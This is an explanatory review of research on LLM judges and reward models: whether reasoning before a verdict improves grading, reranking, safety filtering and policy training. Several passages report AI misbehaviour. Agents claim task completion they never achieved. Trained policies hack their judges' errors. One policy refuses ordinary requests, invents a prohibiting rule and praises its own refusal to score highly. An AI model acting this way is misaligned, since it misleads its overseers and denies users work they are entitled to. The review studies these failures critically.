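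Most of the loss in grading comes from how the score is read. Across the four judges, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when Wang, Zhang and Choi used the average score, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most probable one, so a developer who reads only the printed grade would see little difference. With the most probable score, GPT-4o was 1.1 points more accurate when it reasoned first.

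Each of these judges wrote only one critique. Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques should restore some of the lost spread, because different critiques can lead to different scores. But this works only if those scores vary in proportion to the judge's real uncertainty.

### Ranking search results

A reranker is a model that reorders the passages a search has found. A pointwise reranker scores each passage separately for its relevance to the query, much as a pointwise reward model scores an answer. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) trained rerankers on the same data with and without reasoning. Reasoning consistently lowered accuracy, and the drop was greater in larger models.

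The paper's explanation is that reasoning pushes the model toward calling each passage either relevant or irrelevant, whereas good ranking depends on recognizing partial relevance. For example, a passage about a film's cast may be somewhat useful to someone asking where the film was shot. If the reranker gives every such passage a firm No, it can't rank them above useless ones.

The standard reranker still performed better when this study sampled several chains of reasoning, so the loss isn't just due to noise in a single chain. The training labels may be partly responsible, since the study suggests generating relevance scores "beyond binary labels" as a remedy. Training a model to argue for Yes or No gives it little incentive to write that a passage is somewhat relevant.

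Listwise rerankers, which take in many passages at once, show a milder problem. In the examples from *Stop Overthinking* (2026), the model picks an order, rechecks it repeatedly, changes it slightly and then returns to its first choice without finding new evidence. The extra text takes more computation without improving the ranking. To fix this, the study trains the model on its own shorter chains of reasoning, which keep one brief check. For this kind of task, it may be more useful to ask how long the model should reason than whether it should reason at all.

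### Detecting harmful text with few false alarms

A judge's overall accuracy can rise while it becomes less useful at the threshold a developer needs. A safety filter that blocks 10% of harmless texts would annoy too many users, so the developer may set a limit of 1%. To meet that limit, the developer raises the score at which the filter blocks a text. The relevant measure is then recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter still catches.

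*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a Llama-3-8B model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. With reasoning, the model's accuracy was 80.6%. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. The table shows its recall under stricter limits.

| Limit on false alarms | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
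|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| **3%** | 32.2% | |
| **5%** | 46.0% | |

The classifier caught more harmful texts without reasoning under a 1% limit than with reasoning under a 3% limit. Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in untrained chat models, in models designed to reason, and in a second task, checking whether an answer agrees with its source documents. Reasoning tended to raise overall accuracy in each case, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

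The cause is again a loss of intermediate scores. For example, if the limit allows ten of 1,000 harmless texts to be blocked, and reasoning leads the classifier to give 30 of them a score of 0.99, the threshold has to go above 0.99, and every harmful text that scored 0.99 or less gets through. If the classifier instead gives those 30 texts a score of about 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 avoids blocking them and still catches the harmful texts that score 0.9. The Llama classifier's scores fit this explanation. With reasoning, they were mostly below 0.1 or above 0.9, and even the wrong ones were extreme, whereas more of them fell between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning.

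Chegini and colleagues cut off the reasoning after each token and read the verdict probabilities at that point to see when the confidence arises. For one harmless text, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way. Some of that rise is guaranteed because they chose texts on which the final verdict was wrongly "unsafe", a weakness that the comparison of recall doesn't have.

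Asking the model to state its confidence in words gave worse results, including zero recall on several datasets under the 1% limit. Combining the scores from the two modes worked better. It kept the higher accuracy of reasoning and most of the recall of direct classification, but it requires running both modes.

Best-of-N selection may be vulnerable for a similar reason, because one wrong answer with a score of 0.99 does more harm than several with a score of 0.6. Chegini and colleagues didn't test selection, and Zhang and colleagues' verifiers did well at it after averaging scores over 32 critiques. So the risk is greatest for a judge that scores each answer after a single critique.

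### Checking a solution step by step

Written reasoning helps most in mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit carries over to other subjects, using MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects that include law and health. They trained four verifiers from the same base model. Two gave scalar scores and two wrote critiques. In each pair, one verifier judged the solution as a whole and the other judged it step by step.

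In mathematics, both verifiers that wrote critiques beat both scalar ones. Outside mathematics, written reasoning still helped when the verifier judged whole solutions. Across the 14 subjects, that verifier was again the best overall and didn't fall clearly behind in any subject, but the critique-writing verifier that judged each step did worse than both scalar verifiers. The pattern held for solutions from five models and for two other base models.

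The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the best verifier also averaged over ten critiques per solution and was trained on critiques from QwQ-32B, while the scalar verifiers were not. The comparison also didn't include a judge that gives a verdict without a critique. On the test questions, the best verifier took about 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as the scalar verifiers, which took 0.0005 seconds.

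Lee and colleagues argue that step-by-step judging fails because errors compound. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and rejects the whole solution if any step fails. If its errors are independent, it accepts a fully correct solution of $T$ steps with probability $0.98^T$:

$$0.98^{5}=0.90,\qquad 0.98^{20}=0.67,\qquad 0.98^{50}=0.36.$$

A verifier that is right about 98% of correct steps therefore rejects a third of correct 20-step solutions.

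Lee and colleagues also prove a more general version. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct if all earlier steps are. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product of these, so its logarithm is the sum of the terms $\log u_t$. A step-by-step verifier makes some error in each term, and the errors add up to a total $\Delta$. If the variance of the errors averages at least $\sigma^2$ per step, then

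$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

Here $k$ is the greatest distance between two steps whose errors can be related, and $\rho$ limits how far such errors can cancel. If $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Sampling a critique adds variance $\tau^2$ per step, which raises the bound.

For whole-solution verifiers, the corresponding bound doesn't depend on length, but the proof assumes that the variance of their errors doesn't grow with length. A long solution could well be harder for any verifier, so the measurements are more informative than the proof. As solutions got longer, the step-by-step verifiers lost more accuracy than the others. Lee and colleagues also found that the correlation between a subject's average solution length and the verifier's gain over choosing the most common answer was −0.61 for the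 step-by-step verifier that wrote critiques and −0.06 for the scalar one. Even with only 14 subjects, the first correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The second is practically zero, although compounding alone would predict a clear decline for both verifiers.

Step-by-step verifiers also have difficulty with solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. These make up 15.3% of the human-marked solutions in ProcessBench. A step-by-step verifier rejects a solution at its first mistake, so it can't give credit for a later correction. Rejection counts as an error here because the label depends on the final answer, though a developer who wants every step to be sound might prefer rejection. When the base model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, whole-solution verifiers improved on these solutions, while step-by-step verifiers got worse.

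The whole-solution verifiers used the intermediate steps and didn't just recognize correct final answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step, accuracy fell sharply.

Training data may explain more of the loss than compounding. Lee and colleagues kept a training critique only if its verdicts matched the labels, which for step-by-step critiques meant every step up to the first mistake. If the teacher matches each label 95% of the time, 77% of critiques pass for a five-step solution but only 36% for a 20-step one. The filter therefore removed many long solutions and left 94,156 step-by-step critiques, compared with 171,780 whole-solution ones. Gains tended to be smaller in subjects where the remaining solutions differed more in length from the test solutions, with a correlation of −0.63.

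Attempts to repair the data didn't settle the question. Better labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a looser filter kept more critiques, but the lengths still didn't match and accuracy didn't improve. All four verifiers were trained by imitation. The larger step-by-step judge in *STEPWISER* was trained by reinforcement learning and did benefit from critiques, so the weakness may come from imitation training more than from step-by-step judging.

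### Judges that are already strong

A strong judge may gain little from long reasoning because a short explanation already covers most of the reasoning it needs. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers to questions about images. Human annotators compared two answers on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy, clarity or creativity. There are 1,000 of these judgments on open-ended tasks such as captioning, and 425 on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and puzzles. The table shows average accuracy without and with a long reasoning phase.

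| Judge | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **InternVL3.5-8B** | 59.1% → 61.0% | 62.0% → 65.9% |
| **Qwen3-VL-8B** | 54.2% → 60.6% | 56.9% → 70.7% |
| **InternVL3.5-38B** | 65.4% → 65.1% | 71.4% → 69.8% |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | 65.5% → 64.9% | 71.4% → 73.9% |

Both small judges improved on both kinds of task. The larger judges lost 0.3 and 0.6 points on open-ended tasks, and on reasoning tasks one gained 2.5 points while the other lost 1.5. None of these changes in the larger judges is reliable, because the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points on open-ended tasks and 2.2 on reasoning tasks. The most cautious interpretation is that reasoning before scoring no longer helped the larger judges on open-ended tasks.

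The way Xiong, Ge and colleagues selected pairs probably made long reasoning less useful. On reasoning tasks, they kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge couldn't pick the winner by solving the problem. They also removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. They prompted judges for a detailed justification even without the reasoning phase, so the baseline already included some written reasoning. The Qwen versions with and without reasoning are separately trained models, while InternVL has one set of weights and a switch that turns reasoning on or off.

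The benefit of reasoning shows a similar decline among judges of computer-using agents, which are models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an agent had completed its task from its last five screenshots and a log of its actions and reasoning. People had labeled all 1,019 runs. More reasoning added 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest judge in this test, 0.9 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest.

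These four results don't measure the same change, even though they look like a smooth decline. The Qwen comparisons turned reasoning on, whereas the Claude comparisons only raised it from a very high setting to the maximum. A gain of 0.4 points also amounts to just four runs. With GPT-5.5, going from medium to very high effort added 1.4 points, more than turning reasoning on did for the larger Qwen model. None of the comparisons showed a loss, but every setting included a brief written thought before the verdict, so the study doesn't show how a strong judge would do with no writing at all.

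Sun and colleagues found that in two thirds of wrong verdicts, these judges accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished, often because the agent claimed that it had. Removing the log of actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing the number of screenshots hardly mattered, so the judges relied mainly on the agent's account. In one run, the agent never ran a command that the task required but claimed success in its closing text. A longer critique based on the same account can repeat the false claim. The judge has to check the claim against the screen to catch the error.

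### Reasoning only when the judge is uncertain

If reasoning helps on some inputs and does harm on others, a judge could decide for each input whether to reason. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called E-GRM that does this. It samples five answers without long reasoning. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

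On MATH, a set of competition problems, long reasoning was skipped for 58% of the problems because the quick answers agreed often enough. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model, with computation in trillions of floating-point operations.

| Version | Accuracy | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full E-GRM** | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
| **Always reasons** | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
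| **Majority vote instead of the scoring model** | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 s |
| **Neither feature** | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 s |

Skipping unnecessary reasoning cut computation and time by about a third each and raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Xue and colleagues report savings of 49% and 62%, which don't match these figures. They attribute the higher accuracy to avoiding mistakes that long reasoning introduces on easy problems. Training may also contribute, because the model had learned to answer easy problems directly and hadn't practiced reasoning about them.

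The MATH results measure how often the system solved problems correctly, not how well it judged other models' answers. As a judge, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues' judge, also built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, always reasons and scored 0.1 points lower on each. Selective reasoning doesn't seem to lower accuracy on these benchmarks, but the two judges were trained differently, and Xue and colleagues didn't test their own judge with reasoning always on.

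Agreement among quick samples is also a weaker signal for a judge than for a problem solver. Five wrong answers to a mathematics problem will seldom match by chance, but a judge that chooses between A and B has only two options. If it guesses at random, at least four of five samples agree with probability

$$\frac{2\,(1+5)}{2^5}=\frac{12}{32}=37.5\%.$$

The judge would therefore skip reasoning on more than a third of the pairs where it is equally likely to pick either response, even though those pairs need it. Requiring all five samples to agree lowers this share to 6.25%. A developer could also get the same information without sampling by reading the probability of A from a single pass.

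Neither method catches confident mistakes. If a judge gives the wrong verdict in 90% of its quick samples, at least four of five samples will agree on that verdict 92% of the time, and in those cases the judge won't reconsider. Uncertainty also doesn't show that reasoning will help. A judge may be unsure which of two stories readers preferred because their taste is hard to predict, and a longer critique won't necessarily make it easier.

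## Which kind gives the better reward for training another model?

No kind of reward model has consistently produced the best policies. Of the two most detailed comparisons, both from 2026, one found that verdict-only judges trained better story writers, and the other found that critique-then-verdict judges trained higher-scoring chat models. In each study, the winning judges most resembled the reference judge that graded the policies, so part of their lead may come from sharing its errors. In both studies, some judges with higher static accuracy trained worse policies.

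### Why accuracy may not carry over

Static accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones and shifts toward whatever the judge overrates. A judging error that was rare in the test set can therefore affect most of the policy's later answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this drift on grade-school mathematics. Open chat models served as verdict-only judges without access to the correct answers, and the GRPO reward was their rescaled probability of Yes. The table shows how a 0.5-billion-parameter policy changed over 150 training steps.

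| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' errors had held it back. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with correct rewards.

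More accurate judges were generally harder to fool, but judges with similar initial accuracy could differ later in training. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct solutions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge initially accepted 28% of wrong ones, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 27%. Later in training, the Llama judge accepted 76% of the policy's wrong solutions and the OLMo judge 89%.

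Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although errors differ in what they teach. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show this for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge picks the winner of each. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy favors the better answer over the worse one than the reference model does, measured in log-probability. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the better answer and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the worse one. The gradients differ by

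$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta.$$

Which way this difference goes depends on how the two answers differ. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of story pairs. The first judge's errors have nothing in common, so their effects on the policy mostly cancel. The second judge's errors all come from favoring stories that end with the hero waking from a dream, so their effects add up and the policy learns to write dream endings.

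In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that a wrong score hardly matters if the policy almost never writes the answer being scored. An error can even help when a policy writes a mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Accurate scores can then leave the policy stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, while a judge that underrates that answer helps the policy move away from it. When Shang and colleagues adjusted a judge's accuracy for the harm each error does, it usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

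Benchmark scores are therefore only a rough guide. Malik and colleagues found that low scores on RewardBench 2 were associated with worse policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. When the reward model and the policy were built from different starting models, the policy often didn't improve, even if the reward model had a top score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy predicted results better for best-of-N selection, where the policy doesn't change and so its answers can't drift, than for reinforcement learning.

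### All three kinds trained on the same labels

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compared scalar-head models with generative judges, some of which wrote critiques. They trained all the models on HelpSteer3's 40,500 human preferences, starting from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The critique-writing judges also learned from the annotators' written reasons. These judges ranked answers much better than the scalar-head models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but their advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used the models to train policies.

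Part of the problem was how verdicts were turned into rewards. The usual reward is the probability that a sampled answer beats a reference answer. The current policy writes the reference by always taking the most probable next token. After a critique, this probability is often close to 0 or 1. If five of eight answers each beat the reference with a probability of 0.99, they get the same reward, so GRPO can't favor the best of the five. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead had the judge compare the eight answers with one another and used each answer's number of wins as its reward.

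The table shows average scores over five benchmarks of chat, knowledge and mathematics. Each score combines results from a policy that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

| Source of the reward | Llama policy, 3-billion judge | Llama policy, 8-billion judge | Qwen policy, 3-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar-head model** | 35.3 | 36.1 | 37.4 |
| **Verdict-only judge, probability** | 36.5 | 36.9 | 37.3 |
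| **Critique-then-verdict judge, probability** | 36.3 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| **Critique-then-verdict judge, number of wins** | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.2 |

When the generative judges' probabilities were used as rewards, all three kinds of reward model gave results within about a point of one another. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found differences of less than 2 points when they varied the order of critique and verdict. Counting wins added 1.9 to 4.0 points, more than any change of reward model did. But it takes 28 comparisons instead of 8 for every eight answers, and the main results don't include a verdict-only judge with win counts, so the improvement may not depend on critiques.

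### Verdict-only judges and short stories

Raychev and colleagues found a larger difference, in favor of judges that don't write critiques. Their reference judge was Qwen3-32B, trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs to name the story with more upvotes. It gave only a verdict and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used its labels on about 21,800 story pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The verdict-only judges learned by imitating the labels, and the reasoning judges through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

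The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size, but this advantage depended on how they learned to reason. The table compares four versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

| Training | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| **None** | 60.0% |
| **Imitating its own successful critiques** | 60.7% |
| **Imitating critiques by Qwen3-32B** | 64.7% |
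| **Reinforcement learning** | 83.2% |

The two imitation methods barely improved on the untrained model. LitBench's own critique-then-verdict judge, which scored below its verdict-only judge, was also trained by imitation.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. Pairs with contradictory verdicts dropped out, and online DPO made the winning stories more likely. To measure progress, the reference judge compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of $D$ points means an expected win rate of

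$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The table shows how far the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge was ahead of the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Verdict-only lead at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion** | 4 billion | −35 |
| **1.7 billion** | 4 billion | 113 |
| **4 billion** | 0.6 billion | 41 |
| **4 billion** | 1.7 billion | 145 |
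| **4 billion** | 4 billion | 135 |
| **4 billion** | 8 billion | 41 |
| **4 billion** | 14 billion | 269 |
| **8 billion** | 4 billion | 302 |

Verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which means the reference judge would prefer the verdict-only policy's story about 67% of the time. In five settings, the lead was too large to be due to chance in the comparisons between stories. However, each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat could turn out differently.

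Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the judge training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, but they moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting errors in the judge training it.

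More training could make a judge more accurate but less useful as a reward for training another model. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its reinforcement learning. The judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

The size of the judge mattered about as much as whether it reasoned. According to a curve fitted to the results, doubling the judge's size raised peak performance (the average of each run's five best snapshots) by 136 points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy had 14 billion parameters and gave only a verdict, so it can help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains.

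### Limits of the story results

The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and results from untrained judges suggest that the method matters. With the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model as judge, the policy peaked at 542 when the judge reasoned and at 476 when it gave only a verdict. Training the judges raised these peaks to 803 with reasoning and 961 with only a verdict. The advantage of verdict-only judges appeared only after training, so it probably doesn't come from a general weakness of written reasoning.

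The choice of reference judge may also have favored the verdict-only judges. The reference judge came from the same model family, used the same verdict format and was trained by the same method. If it made the same mistakes, it would still give a high rating to a policy that exploited them. When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. Most readers would tire of that quickly, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it.

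Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, and it preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of them. The Elo ratings predict about 27 wins out of 40 with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 33 with the 14-billion-parameter ones, but the verdict-only policy won 17 and 25. The sample is small, but the verdict-only lead seems to depend heavily on which model is judging. Qwen3-235B was also a verdict-only judge from the Qwen3 family, so the check wasn't fully independent.

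### Reasoning judges and general instructions

Liu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored answers to a broad mix of user requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which gave a higher reward the closer their score was to the reference score.

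The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first, then fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

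The reference scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Scores eventually declined with a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, though the policies trained with it peaked higher than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Agreement with the reference judge did not predict these results. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

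| Judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning, 14 billion** | 87.8 | Fell |
| **Non-reasoning with rubrics, 14 billion** | 89.7 | Fell |
| **Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4 billion** | 85.1 | Fell |
| **Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8 billion** | 86.0 | Fell |
| **Reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning, 4 billion** | 85.9 | Rose |
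| **Reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning, 8 billion** | 89.3 | Rose |

The rubric experiment tested whether a non-reasoning judge lacked only information about what to look for. The reference judge wrote specific criteria for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received them both in its own training and while policies were being trained against it. This judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still ended up with low reference scores, so providing the criteria was evidently not enough.

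The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate shorter reasoning from the same reference model. When the judges wrote about 43 tokens, the reference scores of the policies trained with them fell badly. With about 200 tokens the policies did better, but on average still did not match those trained with judges that wrote about 980.

### How the policies earned high scores

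A policy could earn a high reference score without becoming more helpful. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from their Llama policy and found that it had learned to manipulate judges. It refused ordinary requests, invented a rule prohibiting them, and added text praising its own refusal. The reference judge kept rewarding these answers even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn about the pattern.

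The same policy also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena Hard v2, higher than much larger commercial models. A different model, GPT-4.1, compares the answers in that benchmark, so the manipulation wasn't specific to one judge.

Both kinds of judge in this study failed as a way to train a useful assistant. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges fooled only the judge used in training, while at least one policy trained with reasoning judges also fooled stronger judges. The second failure is harder to detect because the policy would pass the usual check with a stronger model.

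### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways besides their results:

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Short stories | General requests |
| **Reference judge** | Qwen3-32B, verdict-only, trained on readers' votes | gpt-oss-120b, reasons at length, not trained further |
| **Training of reasoning judges** | Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Imitating the reference judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
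| **Judge's input** | Two answers | Mostly one answer |
| **Policy training** | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| **Main measure** | Best point in training | Whole course of training |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the reasoning judges were trained. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges never saw the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues also left that reasoning out and trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, the policies trained with those judges failed too. Both studies suggest that a reasoning judge rewarded only for correct verdicts is accurate on fixed pairs but unreliable as a source of rewards.

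One possible reason, from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is that a judge can reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two critique-writing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further with rewards for correct verdicts alone, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of unsound reasons rose to 46.9%. If a judge picks the right answer because of the answer's bullet points, for example, it will reward a policy for adding more of them.

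The length of training may be one reason why verdict-only judges worked well for stories and badly for general requests. Liu, Yu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges also improved their policies at first, and comparing only the peaks, as Raychev and colleagues did in their main comparison, would have missed the later decline. The ratings for stories stop at about 460 steps, so a similar decline could have come later. However, step counts can't be compared directly across the two training methods.

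The reference judges are another likely cause, because each study's reference had more in common with the winning judges than with the losing ones. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges may fall back on their original model's preferences when a policy's stories become unlike anything in the training data. The reference and the verdict-only judges would then agree because of their shared origin. The researchers propose testing this by comparing the reference judge with the untrained Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in policy training. Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning judges had copied their reference's reasoning directly, so they may have copied its weaknesses too.

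Other differences seem less important. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison with judges that saw two answers at once, and the reasoning judge again trained the policy with the higher reference score. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy is also an unlikely cause, since it made no difference to the outcome for general requests, and story policies reached their highest ratings with the weakest penalty tested. The task could still matter, because it is easier to check in a critique whether an answer follows an instruction than whether a story is enjoyable. But the reasoning judges were more accurate on stories too, so any such effect would have to arise during policy training.

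To separate these causes, researchers could train verdict-only and reasoning judges on the same labels, give the reasoning judges both kinds of training, and have two dissimilar reference judges grade every policy. They would also need human raters to compare the finished policies, which neither study did. Raters would soon have seen through the Llama policy's refusals.
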